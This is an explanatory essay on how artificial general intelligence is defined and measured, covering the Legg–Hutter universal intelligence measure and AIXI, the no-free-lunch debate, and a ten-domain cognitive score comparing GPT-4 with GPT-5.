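# What General Intelligence Means and Whether Physics Limits It

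## The two questions and the terms they need

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with broad cognitive ability at about the human level. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a machine that far exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was about to, while other researchers think it is years away or doubt that the term has a definite meaning.

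The dispute involves two questions: what general intelligence is, and whether anything in physics prevents machines from having more of it than humans do. The first is partly a decision about how to use a word, which no experiment can make. The second depends on the first, because nobody can work out whether nature allows more of a quantity without first saying what the quantity is.

### Generality and performance

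Calling one machine more intelligent than another may mean that it can do more kinds of things, or that it does certain things better. A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but it can do almost nothing else. The first large language models, which learned to predict the next word of a text, could attempt a poem, a translation or a piece of code, but the results were often bad. The science writer George Musser uses the same two cases in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* to argue that the level of intelligence is a separate dimension from generality.

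The usual definitions of the two dimensions come from Google DeepMind, where Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, defined performance as depth, meaning how a system compares with humans on a given task. Generality is breadth: the range of tasks on which the system reaches a chosen threshold of performance. So the breadth of a system depends on where one sets the threshold. A chatbot that writes passable essays on fifty subjects is broad if passable is good enough. If the bar is the work of a professional essayist, the same chatbot may clear it on none of the fifty. In their table of examples, Morris and colleagues put the ChatGPT of 2023 among the general systems, at the lowest level of performance. The chess program Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, went among the narrow systems that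 outperform every human. (They listed calculator software too, but as something that is not AI at all.)

Researchers disagree about how well a general system must perform to count as AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in 2023 that the language models of the day already qualified, since they could discuss a wide range of topics in many languages and carry out tasks they had not been specifically trained for. Morris and colleagues at DeepMind replied that a model that writes code or does mathematics but is not reliably right is not yet general in a useful sense. Both sides saw much the same behaviour, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig used "general" to describe a kind of machine, while the DeepMind group also required a standard of competence.

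Breadth also comes in degrees, though the DeepMind table has only two columns for it, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead rank it in five steps by the number and variety of tasks an agent masters. No such scale can extend to every task, because, as Majumdar (2026) points out in *The Relativity of AGI*, no algorithm can solve some problems, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will ever halt. If one restricts the class to solvable tasks, the meaning of "general" depends mostly on the restriction chosen.

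In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural, because cognitive abilities trade off against one another. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, but for related reasons they plan badly. This is a good argument against a single all-purpose faculty, but it doesn't rule out the more modest claim that some systems can do more kinds of things than others, which is all we need to compare their breadth.

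### How the term AGI arose and drifted

Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technologies. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. The usage did not spread. A few years later, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* dates the exchange to about 2002 and the book to 2005. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates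 the exchange to 2001 and the book to 2007, which is the date on the book itself.

Goertzel preferred "artificial general intelligence" to its main rival, "strong AI", partly because "strong AI" implied that everyone else's systems were weak, which seemed an unfair description of systems like IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a programmed computer could really have a mind. He liked, too, that "general intelligence" recalled the g factor, the common statistical factor behind people's positively correlated scores on different mental tests.

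The new name expressed some researchers' complaint that their colleagues had settled for machines that mastered one game at a time, such as Deep Blue, which had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that the term was meant to return to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative way of dividing her colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time, although some of the "narrow" work later helped to advance machine intelligence generally.

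Since then the meaning has changed in two ways. First, the range of tasks has shrunk. In 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics". As robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, most definitions dropped physical work and kept what a person can do at a computer. *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, in Science News, describes a further narrowing to computer work that has economic value.

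The level of performance people mean by AGI has risen. Goertzel and the other pioneers expected AGI to lead to ASI because, as he told Musser, "The human level is an arbitrary point", but they regarded the two as separate stages. Agüera y Arcas finds that many people who say AGI now mean ASI. One of OpenAI's descriptions of AGI, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", already sets the level above human. Legg still separates the stages. In an interview reported by The Decoder, he describes a "minimal AGI" that can do the cognitive tasks most people can do, then a "full AGI" that covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, and ASI beyond that.

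The upper term, ASI, also has an imprecise boundary. Morris and colleagues apply it to a general system that outperforms all humans, so a machine only slightly better than the best person at every task would qualify.

The policy researcher Helen Toner describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. She thinks the term was useful as a general direction when every existing system was far from meeting any of the definitions, because the differences between them hardly mattered, but that it stopped being useful around 2022. Machines' abilities turned out to be very uneven, so they can meet different definitions at very different times. If they had improved evenly, from the level of a preschooler to that of a graduate, they would have met all the definitions at about the same time.

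### What "human-level" can mean

Every version of the term relies on a comparison with people, and the result depends on which people are chosen. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They would give the sample and the machine the same tests of ten cognitive faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition, and record the share of people the machine outperforms on each. A machine above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample in every faculty. Far fewer than half of the people would meet that standard themselves, because most people are below the median at something.

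The DeepMind levels of 2023 instead compare machines with adults who already have the skill in question. For English writing, that means people who are literate and fluent in English. A machine could therefore write better than the median adult in the world and still fall below the median of this group. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, complain that many published comparisons rely on people who were easy to recruit, often graduate students or paid online volunteers. They propose replacing the single human score with a difficulty scale based on the whole world's population. With a base of ten, one person in ten could do a task at level 1, one in a hundred could do a task at level 2, and so on. Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so they use a language model to extrapolate from school and cognitive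 tests. The scale is clearer than "human-level", but any errors in the extrapolation will affect it.

Some critics reject the average person as a standard. Legg has remarked that some sceptics now set the bar so high that most humans would fail it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, answers that people are bad at multi-digit arithmetic and that nobody would buy a calculator for being better than the average human. Legg is comparing machines with people, while Marcus is describing what a buyer may expect of a machine, and a system could meet either standard without meeting the other.

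"Human" can also mean humans collectively. No individual has both composed great symphonies and founded new sciences, so Legg's "full AGI" already draws on the achievements of many people. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that human intelligence resides in a "collective brain", in which each generation learns from the last and adds to the stock of knowledge. On that reading, a machine equal to one excellent chemist is still well short of the human level, which is closer to that of the whole chemistry profession.

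Companies usually wrap a model in a harness, the software that controls its memory, tools and actions. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model. Burnell and colleagues compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, but they concede that tools can spoil a test. For example, a quiz on historical events no longer measures a system's memory if the system may search the internet. They say that the people it is compared with should at least have the same tools.

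By late 2026 those tools could include another AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can build AI agents, had two people attempt each task with a soft limit of four hours. They could use Claude Code, a coding assistant, running the model Claude Opus 4.8. An automated agent running the same model did worse than the better of the two people on most tasks. This compares a model working alone with a person who can use the same model, and the result could easily be different against an unaided programmer.

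### Three senses of "possible"

Something is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. It is practically possible if people could achieve it with knowledge and resources they can obtain, and near-term if they could do so within a few years. Everything near-term is therefore practically possible, and everything practically possible is physically possible, but the reverse does not hold.

A crewed voyage to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, would cover a little over four light-years. Physics allows a ship to travel at a tenth of the speed of light, and at that speed the trip would take about 44 years. But a 1,000-tonne ship at that speed has a kinetic energy (½*mv*²) of about 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules, roughly three quarters of what humanity uses in a year, and no existing engine could deliver it. At the speed of the Voyager 1 probe, the journey would take more than 70,000 years. "Humans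 can travel to another star" is therefore true if it means that physical law allows the trip, but false if it means that people could make it in the next few years. Whether the trip is practically possible is an open question, because the answer depends on engines and economies that do not exist yet.

The same claim about machines can be true as a statement about what is physically possible and false as a forecast. Thermodynamics and the theory of computation bear on what is physically possible. A forecast for the next few years also needs facts about chips, money, electricity and the recent pace of progress. A person who says that no law of physics forbids superhuman machines therefore does not contradict one who says that nobody will build them this decade.

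Forecasts depend on the definition too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites surveys in which experts' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, while their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The experts made these forecasts before the models of 2026 existed, but the gap of nearly seventy years came from the wording of the question.

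### How a definition settles what counts as evidence

In 2023, researchers at Microsoft reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Aguilera Briones observes that people largely agreed on what the model had done and argued mainly about whether that amounted to general intelligence. More tests of the same sort could not have settled the argument, because the leading definitions of general intelligence measure different quantities.

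A dispute from February 2026 concerned whether behaviour alone is enough to show intelligence. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does, because we credit other people with intelligence from their behaviour and conversation, without looking inside their heads. Commenting under Daily Nous' report on the article, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a big enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, would behave just as well and have no intelligence. For him, knowing how a system produces its answers is part of the evidence. We trust behaviour in other people partly because we already know that a human brain produces it.

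They would also disagree about whether the amount of training a system needs bears on its intelligence. Chen and colleagues say that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays no worse than one who took a single year, so the enormous amount of text a language model learns from does not count against it. Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to train on the entire internet.

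Suppose a model passes a bar exam. If general intelligence is a profile of human cognitive abilities, the pass is evidence about a few of them, such as knowledge and reasoning. If it is efficiency in learning new skills, we can't infer much from the pass until we know how much legal text the model had already seen. If it is defined by paid work, we need to know whether the model could do a lawyer's job. If it is defined by reward across all computable environments, the exam is one environment among infinitely many.

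## Reward across all computable environments: the Legg–Hutter measure

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, also helped write the most mathematical definition of general intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence since about 1900 had in common. Most describe an individual that has something to gain from its surroundings and cannot know in advance everything it will meet there. Legg and Hutter condensed this into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then turned that phrase into a formula that gives any agent a number.

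### The formula

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An environment sends an agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. For example, the environment might toss two coins while the agent guesses how many will land heads, earning a dollar for each right guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head. If they are biased, a good agent will learn this after some rounds and change its guess. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, puzzle or test fits this format, because the tester can give rewards for anything.

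An agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum (Σ) runs over every environment μ in a set E. The letter π (pi) stands for the agent, μ (mu) for an environment and Υ (upsilon) for the Legg–Hutter score. E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, as long as the total reward it pays never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment in bits, so 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit.

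The cap on total reward addresses how to weigh early rewards against later ones. Suppose one agent immediately finds an action worth 0.9 a round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count. Legg and Hutter did not want to add a number for this to the definition, so they let each environment's own schedule of rewards determine how much early and late rounds matter.

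K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. For a trillion random coin flips, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the list itself. For an environment, K is the length of the shortest program that specifies its rules. A program needs a computer to run on, so the definition requires a reference machine, a fixed idealised computer that can run any program.

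Infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight, so Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones. They base this choice on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Their example is the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue it with 10, but the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits all four numbers and gives 58 next. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, and their measure likewise gives higher scores to agents that bet on simple patterns. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

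An example with three environments shows how the weights work. In "Repeat", the agent earns reward by pressing the same button as in the previous round, and in "Alternate" by switching buttons. In "Slide", it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a tiny reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a much larger one. Agent A is stubborn and short-sighted, while agent B adapts and plans ahead.

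| Environment | Complexity | Weight | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Alternate | 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Slide | 8 bits | 0.0039 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

A's score is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.0625 × 0.2 + 0.0039 × 0.1, or about 0.238. The same sum for B is about 0.210. A scores higher even though its unweighted average over the three environments is only 0.40, against 0.83 for B. B's perfect result in Slide adds less than 0.004 to its score.

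The weighting also explains why the chess computer Deep Blue would score very low. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter argue that a very basic learner, which keeps a table of the actions that have paid off after each observation, would score higher. They did not know where a human would rank. Because much of the brain is specialised for the human senses, they thought people might not score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms.

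### How AIXI learns and plans

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the agent with the highest possible score. It is not told which environment it is in, so it starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and uses the weights 2^(−K(μ)) as its initial degrees of belief. If the three environments above were the only ones, AIXI would initially give Repeat a probability of about 79%, Alternate 20% and Slide 1%.

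After each observation, AIXI updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of hypotheses under which the observation was likely and lowers that of the others. Suppose the first few observations are impossible in Repeat but equally probable in the other two. The probability of Repeat falls to zero, and AIXI now gives Alternate about 94% and Slide 6%.

AIXI then plans by considering, for each action it could take now, every way the interaction could continue and how much reward each continuation would bring. It weights the rewards by the current probabilities, assumes it will also choose well later, and takes the action with the greatest expected total. The environment then responds, and the cycle repeats.

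This procedure also determines when AIXI explores. AIXI tries an unfamiliar action if it expects what it may learn to bring enough reward later. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that AIXI, unlike programs that get a bonus for novelty itself, stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain.

AIXI has the maximum score almost by construction. The formula multiplies an agent's reward in each environment by that environment's weight and adds up the results. This sum is the reward you would expect the agent to earn if you did not know the true environment and used the weights as probabilities, and AIXI always acts to maximise that expectation. Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had designed to match AIXI's equations, so AIXI's top score is not independent evidence that either the agent or the measure captures intelligence.

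AIXI does best on a weighted average across environments, but no agent can do best in every one. Legg and Hutter give the example of a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn, handing over the note if the player says yes. After twelve rounds, any sensible player has learned to say yes, but in the thirteenth the man shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

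### The choice of reference machine

A different reference machine might have a built-in instruction for doing the opposite of the last action but need a longer program for repetition. On that machine, Alternate might have a complexity of 2 bits and Repeat 4 bits. A's score would then fall to about 0.107 and B's would rise to about 0.266, putting B ahead even though neither agent has changed.

The choice of universal machine matters more in the Legg–Hutter score than in most uses of Kolmogorov complexity. Any universal machine can imitate any other by first running a translation program, so complexities on two machines differ by at most the length of the longer translator. A few hundred bits hardly matter to a string whose complexity is a billion bits. But the Legg–Hutter score weights each environment by 2 raised to the negative of its complexity, so two extra bits cut the weight to a quarter,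 and a hundred fewer bits multiply it by about 10³⁰.

Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking of agents could change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs reference machines on which AIXI behaves absurdly. One of them gives a large weight to a world that seems normal as long as the agent follows some fixed policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. An AIXI built on this machine follows the policy for as long as it expects some reward from doing so, and therefore never learns that departing from it would not have ended its rewards.

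The policy can be poor. If it predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and the rest incorrectly, AIXI will do the same, which is worse than random guessing. Measured with an ordinary reference machine, such an AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores very close to the maximum under some reference machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a case in which a computable version of AIXI takes no actions.

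Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural one. Requiring that the machine and some standard machine be able to imitate each other with short translators would not exclude all the bad machines. For example, a machine that makes AIXI stick to a given policy whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward can run the standard machine's programs with only ten extra bits. If the policy is simple, the translator in the other direction is short too. The rule also doesn't specify which machine is the standard. Markus Müller tried to identify the natural machines by calculating how readily universal machines simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution.

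AIXI is easier to fix than the measure. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration helps. In Thompson sampling, for example, an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts on it for a while. An agent that explores will eventually test the empty threat, but Leike and Hutter warn that it may also have to take actions it knows will very probably be harmful or dangerous. Exploration also doesn't make the score less dependent on the reference machine.

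Any ranking of agents by reward across all computable environments needs a choice of weights for those environments. Without weights, one agent could be called better than another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that this never happens, because for every agent there is a computable environment that rewards exactly what that agent does at some point and punishes anything else.

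### What AIXI cannot compute or represent

No program can calculate K for every input. To confirm that a program is the shortest, one would have to know what all the shorter ones eventually output. Some of those run forever, and there is no general method for telling which. So nobody can compute an exact Legg–Hutter score or run AIXI.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check this completely, so in practice they test for many particular regularities. If they had defined randomness as passing those tests, somebody could have built a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter argue that researchers should likewise keep the ideal definition of intelligence and look for better tests of it.

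Using a version of the score in which later rewards count for less, Leike and Hutter proved that computable agents can come as close as one likes to the ceiling, AIXI's score. A program could store AIXI's choices for the first million rounds in a table, and if later rounds carry hardly any weight, it would lose hardly any score. But nobody knows how to fill in the table. Some algorithms approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, though Genewein and colleagues say the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains.

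AIXI also cannot model a world that contains itself, because its hypotheses are all computable environments and AIXI is not computable. It therefore cannot consider that its actions might damage the hardware it runs on, or correctly model an opponent that is also AIXI. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans and colleagues extend the theory to agents that are part of their environment, using a class of hypotheses that allows for other universal agents.

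This flaw matters more for AIXI as an ideal than for the score as a way to compare machines. Computer programs are computable, so E can include environments that contain one or more language models.

### No free lunch, and whether general intelligence exists

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made well known in the 1990s, are the standard mathematical argument against a general learner. In the version relevant here, every learning algorithm has the same expected error when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight.

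A three-bit example shows why. There are eight possible sequences, from 000 to 111, and a learner sees the first two bits and predicts the third. A learner that always repeats the second bit is right in four of the eight sequences. So is a learner that always predicts the opposite of the second bit, or one that follows any other fixed rule, because each opening pair is followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another.

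If 000 and 111 instead have a probability of one quarter each and the other six share the remaining half equally, the learner that repeats is right with probability 2/3 and its rival with probability 1/3. Legg and Hutter make this point in reply to critics who used the theorem against them. The theorem assumes a uniform distribution over problems, and they do not use one. Their reply is correct, but it doesn't explain why we should use their weights rather than others. The theorem shows that a learner can beat chance on average only if some problems count for more than others, but it doesn't determine which ones should.

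The same issue lay behind a public argument in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun had already said in a Paris talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, that human intelligence is "actually quite specialized", so calling it general is a misnomer.

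Hassabis objected that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that brains and today's large AI models are general in the sense that, with enough time, memory and data, they could in principle learn anything computable. LeCun replied that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary.

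General intelligence is not shown to be an empty idea by the fact, which LeCun rightly points out, that people handle only a small part of the logically possible problems. Alison Gopnik's point about trade-offs between abilities does not show this either. If all possible problems count equally, a person scores the same as a random guesser, so anyone who thinks people are more general than Deep Blue is already giving some problems more weight than others.

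Hassabis's "in principle" is too generous. Legg and Hutter remark that a system given a very long time might solve a problem by trying a vast number of possible solutions, which takes little intelligence. The difference between agents lies in how much they achieve with limited experience, and by that measure people may be very good at some kinds of problem and poor at others. LeCun has since moved closer to a similar view. In 2026 he suggested that current language models are not intelligent because real intelligence appears when one solves new problems without prior training, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*.

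### General relative to which tasks

In January 2026 Majumdar argued that the sentence "this system is an AGI" has no definite meaning until one specifies a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance, and a budget for resources such as computing power, memory and time. His central proof applies to any agent that does better on some tasks than on others. If the required standard lies between the two levels of performance, the agent qualifies when the distribution contains only the tasks it does better on, and fails when it contains only the others. Requiring good performance under every distribution does not solve the problem, because an agent's worst result over all distributions is its result on its worst task.

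Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the task distribution can destroy an agent's status as AGI, but this is true only of agents that barely qualify. Suppose the standard allows failure on 5% of tasks. An agent that fails on 4.9% can lose its status if just over 0.1% of the distribution moves to a task it cannot do. For an agent that fails on 1%, about 4% of the distribution would have to move.

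Legg and Hutter specify a family of tasks (all computable environments), a distribution over them (2^(−K(μ)) on a stated reference machine) and a measure of performance (total reward). They deliberately leave out a resource budget. They say that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. Their measure therefore ignores the energy, time and hardware an agent uses, except where these affect its reward.

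Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, also define generality as expected performance over a distribution of tasks, and see no need for a hidden property called intelligence behind it. They warn that two systems with the same average score are not equivalent if one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other only on trivial ones. A single Legg–Hutter score can hide the same difference.

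### What would count as evidence about a real system

Legg and Hutter sketched a test in which a computer would generate random programs, treat each as an environment for the agent, and weight the agent's reward by the program's length. A measure of complexity that also counts running time would make the weights computable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, set out to build a practical test along these lines. In José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, an older, related test, the subject gives the next item in sequences of known complexity. For example, *a, d, g, j* has complexity 9 (the answer is *m*), and *a, a, z, c, y, e, x* has complexity 12 (the answer is *g*). People have taken the C-Test with plausible results, but Legg and Hutter object that it only requires the subject to predict, while an agent in the world also has to act.

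To estimate a language model's intelligence on this measure, one would total the reward it earned in thousands of unfamiliar environments, including the rounds it lost while working out the rules. Very simple environments would count the most. An environment with a complexity of 20 bits has a weight of less than a millionth, and any environment involving law or medicine would need a far longer description. A model that passed the bar exam but kept failing at games like Alternate would score badly. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, acknowledge the criticism that an average over all computable worlds is the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in ours. One could choose a reference machine that favours worlds like ours, but that choice would then determine much of the result.

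It is also unclear what to test. AIXI starts with no experience, whereas a language model has already trained on a large part of the internet. Genewein and colleagues say the proper counterpart of AIXI is the model's architecture together with its training algorithm, and that one should compare a finished model with an AIXI that has seen the same data. Some systems hardly fit the format. Ng (2025) points out in *On the Definition of Intelligence* that a program that generates pictures often has no clear environment, goal or reward. Judges' ratings of the pictures can serve as the reward, but then the score depends on the judges' taste.

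Some kinds of evidence would have no bearing. Legg and Hutter do not care whether a system is conscious, whether it understands what it does, or whether its answers come from a gigantic look-up table, as long as it performs well across the environments. (The look-up table objection is the philosopher Ned Block's, from 1981; Tim Maudlin's comment was a recent use of it.)

Majumdar argues that no program can correctly decide for every agent whether it is an AGI. A tester can still estimate a system's average score from a sample of tasks, which could show that one model outscores another on a stated reference machine. This would not establish that either model is an AGI, because the Legg–Hutter scale does not specify a human-level score. *From AGI to ASI* sets AGI at roughly the ability of the median human and uses the Legg–Hutter score only as an informal guide. To find the score that corresponds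 to that level, somebody would have to test a representative group of people in the same environments.

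## A human cognitive profile: the ten-domain AGI score

Psychologists have given mental tests to large groups of people for more than a century, so their results can be a starting point for setting a human standard for machines. Some researchers now define AGI as a machine with the range of abilities that these tests reveal in people.

### The g factor and the layers beneath it

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's results in subjects such as classics, French and mathematics. Children who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Researchers have since found the same pattern, which they call the positive manifold, in nearly every collection of mental tests. Spearman suggested that one common factor, g, contributes to every score.

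Factor analysis, which grew out of his work, is a way of finding a few unobserved quantities that would explain the correlations between many tests. Suppose that vocabulary scores correlate with g at 0.8, arithmetic scores at 0.7 and puzzle scores at 0.6, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. If g is all that the tests have in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their correlations with g. Vocabulary and arithmetic then correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and puzzles at 0.48, and arithmetic and puzzles at 0.42. Researchers see only these three correlations between tests and use them to calculate each test's correlation with g. For example, multiplying 0.56 by 0.48 and dividing by 0.42 gives 0.64, the square of vocabulary's correlation with g.

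With more tests, one factor no longer explains all the correlations between scores. Vocabulary and general information scores, for example, correlate more strongly than g alone would predict. Researchers therefore give each cluster of closely related tests its own factor. These factors also correlate with one another, and g is the higher-level factor that accounts for those correlations.

Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory is the most widely used map of cognitive abilities. Kevin McGrew built it from John Carroll's 1993 survey of factor-analytic studies and Raymond Cattell and John Horn's theory, which separates reasoning about new problems from acquired knowledge. The map has the general factor, g, at the top, broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as spatial scanning, at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists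 sixteen broad abilities from McGrew's version, including reading and writing, short-term memory, reaction speed and smell. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow CHC theory.

The theory describes how people differ, and several mechanisms could produce those differences. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores could correlate positively without a single general ability. If each test drew on a random selection of many small independent abilities, any two tests would share some of them, so their scores would correlate.

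### Ten domains with ten points each

The most detailed attempt to apply the map to machines is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose 33 authors include McGrew and Gary Marcus. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". It leaves out physical abilities and the senses of smell and touch, and divides the remaining abilities into ten domains worth ten points each, so an AGI scores 100.

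| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a hidden rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
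| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain's ten points are divided among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth four points. Deduction and working out what other people know or believe are worth two points each, and planning and adapting to an unstated rule are worth one each. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the kinds of task a system must handle and give examples, but they don't fix a set of questions. A company could train its model on a fixed set. Testers working from a description can write new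 questions or use the best benchmark available at the time, but two testers may give the same system different scores.

Of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, seven came from reasoning and six from mathematics. Another ten came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 scored zero because the version tested could not take in or produce images or sound.

Many of the 43 points that GPT-5 still lacked also involved sight and hearing. It missed six points for visual processing and four for auditory processing. It missed another six for working memory, all for remembering images and sounds or connecting the two, but got full marks for working memory with text. It was also slow at several of the speed tasks that use images or audio.

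Poor vision may also explain some of the points that models lose for reasoning. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), an essay co-written by one of the definition's authors, discusses Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test in which the subject completes a pattern of shapes. The best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they read a description of the pattern than when they saw the picture, and with the description they beat most people. Poor vision therefore lowers a model's score in several domains, and better vision could raise it in all of them.

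GPT-5 lost four more points for making things up. One sample question is about the key strategy of Napoleon's South African campaign, and the right answer is that there was no such campaign. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts taken without internet access, GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions. Anthropic's Claude models gave false answers much less often. Khoja and Hiscott take this as a sign that ordinary engineering can fix the problem.

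### The zero for long-term memory storage

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. Training sets a language model's numerical weights, and later conversations with users do not change them. The model can use whatever is in its context window, the text it can process at one time, but that information does not carry over to a new session. A person with the same limitation could read a colleague's report and discuss it intelligently, but would not remember it the next morning.

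Developers get around this by putting more into the context window, such as an entire codebase. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strong ability, here working memory, compensates for a missing one. They say it is expensive and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it learns. Khoja and Hiscott thought this was the only domain that needed a breakthrough, one about as big as the first reasoning models in 2024.

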